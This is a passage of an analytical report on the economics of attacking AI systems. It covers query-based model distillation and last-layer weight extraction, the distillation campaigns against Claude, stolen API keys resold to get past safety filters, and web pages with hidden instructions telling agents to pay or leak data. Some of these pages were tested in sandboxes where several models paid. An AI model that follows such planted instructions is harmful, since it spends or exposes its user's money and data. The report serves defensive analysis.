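Even then, there might not be many victims. Only 0.9% of the patients in the experiment's training data had HIV, so 1,000 reminders for such patients would include about nine people with HIV, and the model would miss some of them. Abortion was more common, at 7.7%, or about 77 people in 1,000. The crew would have to contact each person, persuade them that it had proof and collect the money. It might also find the same diagnoses more easily by reading the rest of the stolen email.

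A relative or a clinic's billing clerk would have the appointment details without stealing anything. They might want to know about only one patient, perhaps during a divorce, so the attack wouldn't need to work on anyone else. For them, a model that leaks private data could be worth querying even if it would never support a criminal business.

The company can make patients' data harder to recover by removing names before training, but the software that does this misses some names, and other details can still identify a patient. If the company's chatbot can also look up patients' current files, an attacker would gain more by tricking it into opening one than by trying to extract old notes from its training data.

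## Copying models and stealing paid access to them

A rival developer can save months of work by querying a model to make a good copy of it. The largest known copying campaigns come from companies that already sell their own models. Ordinary criminals have little use for a copy, and those who wanted to profit from expensive models found it easier to steal customers' accounts and rent them out.

### How to copy a model by querying it

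Most commercial models run on their owner's servers. Customers' programs reach the models through an application programming interface (API), and each customer has an API key, a long password the owner uses to identify whom to bill. The customer sees the model's answers but not its weights.

To copy a model that classifies images, an attacker sends it unlabelled pictures, saves the labels it returns and trains a new model on them. Distilling a chatbot takes more steps:

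1. The copier collects prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty programs.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It often asks for the reasoning too, because worked steps are better training material than bare results.
3. It discards poor answers. With programming tasks, it can run the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to give the words of the teacher's answers a higher probability.
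5. It tests the student and collects more answers on the tasks where the student is weak.

The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, then train the student to produce answers that score well. Neither method recovers the teacher's weights.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) distinguishes two motives for copying a model: theft, where the attacker wants a model that competes with the original, and reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack, for example by practising on a copied filter that nobody is watching. Reconnaissance could interest criminals, but the phishers who got past commercial detectors mostly seem to have needed only an image editor.

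### When copying costs more than building

The usual argument for stealing a model is that it costs less than developing one. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, checked this with a simple formula:

cost = number of examples × (price of each label + cost of collecting each example)

The developer and the attacker each have their own figures, and copying pays only if the attacker's total is lower. Shafran and colleagues apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Anyone can gather such pictures from the web almost for free. At Amazon's price of four cents a label, the developer pays:

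60,000 × $0.04 = $2,400

An attacker who has no suitable pictures can use software to generate artificial ones. One attack of this kind needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling the original pictures only if:

20,000,000 × price per label < $2,400

price per label < $0.00012

A dollar would have to buy more than 8,300 answers. If the model's owner charged even a tenth of a cent per answer, the copy would cost $20,000.

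The attack needs so many queries because artificial pictures seldom resemble the ones the model was built for. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has about a one in ten million chance of resembling a CIFAR-10 picture. The model's labels for random patterns may reveal little about how it tells cats from dogs, and the attacker doesn't know which queries are useful.

An attacker who already has 3,000 pictures like the originals is much better off, and could pay up to 80 cents a label before the bill reached $2,400. But people would label the same pictures for $120, or four cents each, so the attacker has no reason to use the model unless its labels cost less than that. Shafran and colleagues conclude that such an attacker is using the model as a labelling service, which may not be the cheapest one.

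| | Developer | Attacker with artificial pictures | Attacker with similar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 60,000 | 20 million | 3,000 |
| Price per label | $0.04 | Must be below $0.00012 | Must be below $0.80 |

Attackers who use artificial pictures also have trouble knowing when to stop. With an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy went up and down as the attack continued. The copy was right 51% of the time after 7.4 million queries and 74% of the time after 8.8 million. Without real pictures to test on, an attacker who stopped at either point wouldn't know how accurate the copy was. Nguyen and colleagues' own method gives steadier results, but the attacker still has to pay for the queries.

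The formula leaves out the cost of skilled labour and the cost of training, which is higher for an attacker with millions of pictures. It also leaves out the risk that the owner closes the attacker's account halfway through. Including these would make copying look less worthwhile.

For language models, however, the formula often favours the copier, because good answers cost much less to buy than to produce. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes an experiment on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare meanings. The researchers imitated commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300, including about $88 for OpenAI's outputs and $68 for Cohere's.

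The difference can be much larger for a chatbot. Suppose a developer would pay a programmer $20 for each worked solution to a coding problem, and a leading model supplies one for three cents. Ten thousand solutions would cost $200,000 from programmers and $300 from the model. If two thirds of the model's solutions were useless, the developer could buy 30,000 and keep the 10,000 good ones for $900.

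### Who can use a copy

A rival developer can use those solutions immediately because it has the computers and engineers to train a model and customers who will pay for it. A criminal would have to find customers for a model that is probably worse than the original, pay for the computers to run it, and compete with capable models that anyone can download for free.

Models inside phone apps give some idea of how much criminals want copies, because taking one requires almost no effort. The thief gets the complete model, although copying a file from a phone isn't a model-level attack. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found 1,468 apps with built-in models among 46,753 Android apps. Of the apps with models, 41% left them unprotected, and simple tools recovered the models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save up to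 millions of dollars in licence fees and development costs. Only someone who would otherwise have bought or built such a model would save that money.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who searched far more apps than the researchers did. The operator, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched them automatically for passwords and API keys. This is only one case, but the operator could also have collected the models from the unpacked apps. Anthropic describes a business built on stolen credentials and payment cards, and mentions no trade in models.

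### One layer for $20

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, while another kind of extraction recovers some of its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this second kind could work on commercial language models.

The attack uses the model's last step. Before choosing a token, a language model has worked out a list of internal numbers, and it multiplies this list by a table of weights to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

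scores = W × internal numbers

Here W is the table, which forms the model's last layer. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but the list has only 8,192 numbers. If an attacker collects the full scores for many random prompts, every set after the first 8,192 will be a weighted sum of earlier ones. By counting the sets that aren't such sums, the attacker learns the length of the list, known as the model's width. With more algebra on the same scores, the attacker can also recover W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

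Commercial APIs didn't show the scores for all tokens. OpenAI's showed scores for only the most likely ones, but it also let customers raise the score of tokens they chose. The researchers used this feature to move other tokens into the group shown, then worked out the missing scores from the results.

| OpenAI model | What the attack recovers | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | The whole last layer | Under $20 |
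| gpt-3.5-turbo | The width only | Under $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | The whole last layer | Under $2,000 (estimate) |

The researchers had OpenAI's permission to extract the layers and deleted the data afterwards. They did not carry out the $2,000 attack.

These prices are low, but the attack copies only the last layer, which nobody can run as a model on its own. In LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. A competitor might pay a little to learn a model's width, which hints at its total size, but a criminal seems unlikely to. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive.

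### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers had together made more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and an answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |
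| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, the use of tools and computers, and image analysis |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

The figures for the three companies add up to 16.55 million exchanges, which fits the stated total, or about 690 per account. MiniMax made nearly four fifths of them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made less than 1%, although a small number of well-chosen answers can be useful in training.

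Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other companies that saw the same activity. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A copy loses value quickly once its original is out of date. MiniMax could keep collecting answers and training on them, but a criminal who had paid for one copy would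 have to start again.

Anthropic has an interest in this dispute. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. But other American companies made similar complaints. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google published a report on adversarial distillation early in the year, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, counted three leading American developers that disclosed extraction campaigns in February.

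The accusations grew over the following months. In April, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios singled out China in a memo about industrial-scale distillation, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and given totals for five of them.

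| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the total in February. Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to it. The totals don't measure how much each company copied. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

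Some of the developers got good prompts for free from their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, but they saw Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. Xiaomi showed its customers its own model's answers, but later ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. These companies had cut the cost of collecting examples in Shafran and colleagues' formula to almost nothing, and the examples were the kind of request their models would have to handle. Criminals without customers can't collect prompts this way.

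In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The document names six companies, including StepFun, which was not in Anthropic's report. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and argues that DeepSeek's publicised training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the value of the data DeepSeek obtained this way. The agencies also say the companies save money on the copying itself by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

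The agencies base their conclusion partly on the scale of the campaigns, which doesn't measure how much the companies' models improved. At least some of the dates are wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither American model came out until after that period. Anthropic reports that distillation produced large gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. The copying therefore plausibly helped a lot, but nobody has published a measurement of how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

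### An attack or a breach of terms

The companies' defenders argue that distillation is normal. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Three months later, Anthropic included SenseTime in its list of companies that distilled Claude.

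Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and uses it on its own models. Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at Fortune, described the disagreement as one about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The answer depends on which part of the campaigns one has in mind, because the accusations cover several different acts:

- Training a competing model on Claude's answers. In February Anthropic described the campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is a complaint about a broken agreement. The three US agencies call the distillation malicious, but they too refer to breached terms of use.
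- Opening accounts under false names. This involves deception, whatever the customer does with the answers.
- Paying with stolen cards or using stolen API keys. The victims here include people and companies with no part in the dispute. Anthropic attributes these thefts to the proxy services, which leaves open how much each developer knew about them.
- Passing off Claude's answers as another model's. This deceives the developer's own customers, and it sent some of their private data to a foreign company.

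Copying a model is an attack on the model itself, but it is less clearly a crime than stealing paid access. American AI companies are in an awkward position when they object to copying, because they defend their own training on copyrighted books as fair use. They can reply that the copiers had agreed to terms that forbade it, while authors usually have no such agreement with AI companies.

A developer's decision to copy a model depends on the likely penalty. So far the penalty has mostly been losing accounts, which a proxy service can replace. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. A government might impose a larger penalty, but China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI companies, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated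 distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

American companies can also make the copies worse. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copiers get less of the detail they want. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. A copier that can't trust the answers has to spend more on checking them. But honest customers mistaken for copiers would also get worse answers, and probably wouldn't know why.

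### Renting out stolen accounts

Criminals profit from expensive models without copying them by stealing paying customers' API keys or cloud accounts. They use the models at the customers' expense and often sell access to others. This is called LLMjacking, which Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* explains as hijacking language models by stealing API keys. It relies on ordinary credential theft and doesn't attack the model itself.

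The best-documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites. They also used software known as a reverse proxy, which relays buyers' requests to the AI service. The proxy adds a stolen key to each request, so the service accepts the request and bills the key's owner. In its complaint, Microsoft connects members of the network with versions of this software and with stolen keys for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

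The network divided its labour much as ransomware groups do. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at different levels of service and price. The users made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. To make this possible, the network also had to get around the models' safety filters. This part of the business did work through the models, and it gave buyers images they couldn't get by paying for a legitimate account.

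Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that the stolen keys were being used, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the network began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

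How much money the network made is unclear. Microsoft gives no prices and no total for its customers' losses. One anonymous email to its lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that might have stolen "millions" from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If the figure were $2 million, each user would have consumed about $570 of service on average. But the writer may have been a rival, or a member of the network trying to shift the blame, so these numbers are weak evidence. CISO2CISO, a site for security managers, refers to "big financial costs" for victims of LLMjacking in general.

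Other criminals use stolen access for their own work. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had stolen AI keys during several break-ins. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Somebody else paid for that use of the model, and the key's owner would at first have looked responsible for the attacks.

Stolen access has many potential buyers. Some want forbidden content, some want a discount, and many live in countries where the leading American companies don't offer their models. The Chinese operators of a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps used resellers to reach Claude, which sent the apps' users about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Resellers' sales show that people will pay to use a model they don't own, though not every reseller uses stolen keys.

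### Why stolen access earns more than a copy

Suppose the crew from the earlier examples wants to sell access to 500 customers for $30 a month each. It can use stolen accounts, or it can spend its $60,000 budget on building a copy through distillation. Each customer uses the model heavily, making requests that would cost $200 a month at the owner's normal prices. Running its own copy would cost the crew a fifth of that, or $40 a month per customer. With stolen accounts, it would pay nothing for computing but would spend $3,000 a month replacing keys that stop working.

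| Per month | Stolen accounts | Copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Computing | $0 | $20,000 |
| Replacing keys | $3,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the copy, spread over a year | $0 | $5,000 |
| Profit or loss | $12,000 profit | $10,000 loss |

The crew breaks even at $6 per customer with stolen accounts, but it would have to charge $50 with a copy, which is probably worse than the original model. Even with a free copy, the crew would lose $5,000 a month on computing. The main advantage of stealing access is that the victims pay for the computing, which would cost them $100,000 a month at normal prices, more than six times what the crew takes in.

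Stolen access also suits criminals who want to do little work, because they can start selling as soon as they find a working key. Most of the search is automated, and AI agents that hold developers' credentials give thieves another place to look. Getting the money is also simpler than in bank fraud, because the buyers pay willingly and have little reason to ask for their money back.

A copy has some advantages, since no company can switch it off and its owner can remove any safety training. These could matter to a criminal who needs a model for years or can't risk having a provider read the requests, but they matter to a reseller only if stolen keys become scarce. In the example, the copy would become the better choice only if the crew had to spend more than $25,000 a month replacing keys, and by then both businesses would be losing money.

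Resellers can make some money from distillation without training a model. According to Anthropic, proxy services often save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts to developers. SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. Martindale considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks because the developer never has to contact the American company.

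Anthropic doesn't report what the transcripts sell for. If each of the crew's 500 customers made 20 requests a day, the crew would collect 300,000 exchanges a month. Selling them at a tenth of a cent each would bring in only $300, but one cent each would bring in $3,000, enough to cover the cost of replacing stolen keys.

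## Web pages that instruct AI agents to pay or reveal data

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions where someone else's AI agent will read them. It may let a thief use whatever the agent has access to, such as a bank card, a mailbox or a folder of company files, whereas a stolen API key lets the thief use the model. It takes far fewer resources to try than poisoning or copying a model. Researchers have found web pages that instruct agents to send money, and criminals advertise tools for writing such pages, but there is much less evidence that anyone earns money this way.

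### Why the attack is cheap

The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an error message:

1. The attacker publishes a page about the error and adds an instruction to buy a licence. To hide the instruction from people, the attacker may write it in white letters on a white background.
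2. The agent searches the web, opens the page and passes its text to the model along with the programmer's request.
3. The model may treat the planted instruction as part of the job.
4. If the agent has a way to pay, it buys the licence.

These attacks require no mathematics or access to training data. Unit 42 found that 85% of the methods attackers used to get around models' safeguards were plain persuasion, such as posing as an administrator or presenting a command as a security update. An attacker can also test the page on their own agent and rewrite it the same day, whereas someone who poisons training data has to wait for a new model. One page can reach every agent that opens it, so reaching twice as many agents costs little more, which is also why phishing became a mass business.

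Delivering instructions to an AI agent can be cheap even when the attacker chooses the victim. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the AI assistant in a digital bank's app. The attacker sent a customer two euro cents, with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a personalised phishing message inside the app. Reaching 1,000 customers this way would cost €20, although the attacker would need their account details and would leave a record of the sending account. The company that ran the test sells security for AI agents and helped the bank deal with the flaw.

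### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Most pages with the typical wording were harmless articles about prompt injection, so the researchers filtered them in three stages. They first searched for common phrases, such as those telling an AI system to disregard its instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of each passage and checked whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

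Even a sincere warning can look like an attack. Unit 42 begins its own article on the subject by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

Most of what Google found fell into six categories:

- **Pranks.** Some site owners wanted to change an assistant's tone of voice.
- **Guidance.** Others asked for AI summaries of their pages to include useful context.
- **Promotion.** Businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. At least one of these texts seemed to come from automated marketing software.
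- **Deterrence.** Some owners wanted to keep AI systems away. One tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading.
- **Data theft.** A small number of instructions asked for private data.
- **Destruction.** Several asked the agent to delete the files on its user's computer.

Google labelled only the last two categories malicious, and the list does not include payment scams. The malicious instructions were crude, and most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw few signs that anyone had adopted the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

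Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. An increase in jokes about deleting files would also have raised the total.

The search has other limits. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and the first filter could miss unusual wording. The search also doesn't cover email, where an attacker can choose who receives the instructions.

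Google attributes the lack of serious attacks to attackers considering the method exotic and difficult, and to AI systems often being unable to carry out the harmful action reliably even when they followed the planted instructions. It expects more and better attacks because newer systems are more useful to a thief and attackers are using agents to cut costs. These explanations are plausible, but the search can't test them because it recorded only the instructions people had planted, not what agents did after reading them.

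### Thirteen attempts to obtain data

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google's report lacks. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

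| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining data | 13 |

(Some instructions had more than one purpose.)

Fewer than one in a thousand of these instructions (13 in total) were meant to obtain data. Nine targeted the AI system's own hidden instructions, which few thieves could sell, and four targeted other secrets.

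The true number is probably higher. The search started from a list of known phrases, so it would have missed a page that presented a payment or a request for data as a routine step. A criminal can also show the instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

Still, most of what the researchers found doesn't look like crime. Site owners had placed about 81% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites. When the researchers found a copy of a page from a year earlier, it already contained an instruction about two thirds of the time, and scam pages usually don't stay up that long.

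54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Some templates appeared on many pages of a single website, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean that criminals share tools. One of the most common templates appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to only two sites.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats.

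| Models | Followed the instruction | Identified it as an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed commercial models | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received a page as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received its original code, which contains clues that the text was hidden. Some models also failed to produce any usable answer when the code was too long for them. In six cases, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

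These rates don't show how often an agent would hand over money, because the models were only writing summaries and many of the instructions were absurd. A request to buy a cheap licence might be much more plausible when an agent is working on a programming task.

### Pages that ask for money

Security companies have found a few pages that ask agents for money. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found. One instructed agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed them to a donation page that used the payment processor Stripe. The instructions on the other pages included promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away and a command to delete files. A page that asked for an API key also mentioned a hidden flag, the usual prize in hacking contests, so it may have been a puzzle.

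Sewani considers the PayPal instruction an attack meant for immediate use, because it specifies the amount and every step. But a joke could be just as specific, and few people would let an agent send $5,000 to a stranger without approving it first. Sewani doesn't report whether the account received any money.

In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases, four of which involved payments: the same $5,000 transfer, a donation, a subscription to a "pro" plan and a $45 pair of running shoes. Some of these pages may belong to real businesses that tried too hard to sell to agents. Across all of Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content checks (9.5%), as in the advertisement for military glasses.

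These reports overlap, so adding up their cases would overstate the total. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the page with the $5,000 transfer, and another company found the running-shoe site again in a later investigation. Sewani suspects organised tooling because several sites used similar wording, but people can also copy wording from published articles. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's and Forcepoint's research and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

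### A $3 licence for fake software

The security company Zscaler described the payment scam with the most detailed public record in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). The company found a website that posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The operator had filled the page with search terms about installing software and fixing errors so that an agent looking for help might find it.

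The operator asked for money in several places. In a block of data that normally describes a page to search engines, the operator presented a $3 developer licence as the fix for an error and linked to a Stripe checkout. The operator repeated the instruction for agents in text positioned off the edge of the screen. The page also contained code for sending 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the operator's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site generated a fake licence key, which could make the purchase look successful.

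People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the operator could also make money from human programmers. The operator's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had ten projects linked to similar websites, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had reported in March. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

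Zscaler tested the scam on an agent that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated system with no real money. The researchers told the agent to work independently and help developers with coding problems. They ran the test with 26 models, four of which paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The missing spending limit may not have mattered much, since most limits would allow a $3 purchase. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the operator may have chosen small sums to stay under such limits and avoid fraud alerts. Requiring a person to approve each payment, as Banker recommends, would probably have helped more.

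Zscaler's results come from a sandbox, although the company describes them as "measurable real-world impact". SC Media's article describes attempts, but its headline gives the impression that real agents paid. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) more carefully describes sites that hide text to manipulate agents into paying. Nobody has shown that this scam took real money from agents, though thieves have done so in other cases.

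The operator's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested. Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. An agent could still have paid by card through Stripe, since that payment would not appear in the wallet. Stripe could check, but neither Zscaler nor SC Media reports any figures from it.

Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its operator had used hidden text to ask AI systems to rank the site first in answers to questions about DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when researchers presented it alongside other websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they presented it alone. Like the fake customer service numbers in AI search results, this scam doesn't need an agent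 that can pay. The AI only has to lead people to the fake site, where the operator can defraud them by ordinary means.

### Tools for sale on criminal forums

In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals were advertising prompt-injection tools on closed forums. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, a company that specialises in email security, described four kinds of tool:

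- An email generator adds white text on a white background, which an AI assistant can read but the recipient can't see.
- A PDF generator hides instructions in an ordinary-looking document. Proofpoint's example was a confidentiality agreement.
- A calendar generator puts the instructions in the agenda of a meeting. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read the agenda before its user has accepted anything.
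- A web page generator can hide instructions in an advertisement, for example in the written description of an image.

Most of the examples were attempts to obtain data, such as spreadsheets, financial records or passwords, so the buyer could still have the usual problem of turning stolen data into money. Some may not work at all. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the instructions in one PDF as intended, because of where the seller's tool had put them.

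According to Proofpoint, criminals have turned to attacking AI systems less than many security leaders may have expected. It speculates that they have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint offers no measurements, but the earnings from ordinary fraud support this explanation. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $123,000, as much as 41,000 payments of $3. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI systems as companies use more of them.

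An advertisement shows only that someone is trying to sell a tool. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Proofpoint had found no evidence of specific attacks that used these tools and described the activity as exploration and testing. The seller also doesn't need to attack any agents to make money, since twenty subscribers would bring in $3,000 a month whether or not the tool works. But selling subscriptions doesn't mean the tools are fake. Ransomware developers also lease out their software, and it works.

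Other studies of criminal forums give more reason for caution. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market full of short-lived brands, inflated prices and scams. Many products are existing models under new names. Current versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, share no code with the original, whose creator shut it down in 2023. Rapid7 treats the advertised prices as only a rough guide because they change quickly.

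Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports similar marketing but doesn't verify the sellers' claims. Some forum members doubted that AI was useful, while others worried that it would put malware writers out of work. Several recruiters wanted to hire people good at writing prompts.

The products in both studies mostly help criminals use AI, for example to write phishing messages, make fake videos or sort stolen files. Neither study describes a trade in tools for attacking other people's agents. That trade may be too new or too private to appear in either study, but Proofpoint's advertisements are weak evidence of an established business.

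### How many agents a $3 scam needs

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the number of agents that can pay. Suppose a criminal rents a tool for $150 a month, asks for $3 each time, and succeeds as often as the scam did in Zscaler's test:

visits needed = monthly cost ÷ (payment × share of agents that pay)

$150 ÷ ($3 × 4/26) = 325

The criminal covers the cost of the tool with 325 visits a month from agents that can pay. If only one agent in a thousand can pay, the criminal needs 325,000 agent visits a month. The scam would be much harder to sustain at the lower success rates from Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test.

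| Success rate | Visits by agents able to pay | All agent visits, if one in 1,000 can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (Zscaler's test) | 325 | 325,000 |
| 4.2% (small models) | About 1,200 | About 1.2 million |
| 0.6% (closed commercial models) | About 8,000 | About 8 million |

A criminal with a more profitable alternative wouldn't switch just to break even. The hypothetical phishing crew expected a profit of $60,000 in three months, or $20,000 a month. To match that with $3 payments, it would need about 44,000 visits a month from agents able to pay, even at Zscaler's success rate. If one agent in a thousand could pay, it would need about 44 million agent visits a month.

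The weakest assumption is that one in a thousand agents can spend money without a person's approval. This share is a guess, since none of these studies measured it. If the true share were one in ten, the page would need only 3,250 agent visits to cover the cost of the tool.

The success rate is also uncertain. Zscaler's 15% is the share of models that paid (four of 26), but the share of visits that end in payment depends on which models are most used by agents that can pay. It could be close to zero if most of these agents run on the 22 models that didn't pay, or far higher than 15% if most run on the four that did. An agent's other instructions and safeguards also affect the result.

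The calculation leaves out labour, refunds and payment fees. Adding one day of skilled work, at the $400 assumed earlier, would raise the cost to $550 and the number of visits needed to about 1,200. The price of the tool matters less, because anyone can write the instructions without it.

Asking for more money would reduce the number of visits needed to cover the tool's cost. At $45, the price of the running shoes, 22 visits would be enough if agents paid just as readily. One payment of $5,000 would cover the tool for nearly three years. But larger sums are more likely to exceed a spending limit, require approval or lead the owner to complain to the bank. The operator of the $3 scam may have given up most of the possible takings to avoid these risks.

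### Hidden instructions in ordinary fraud

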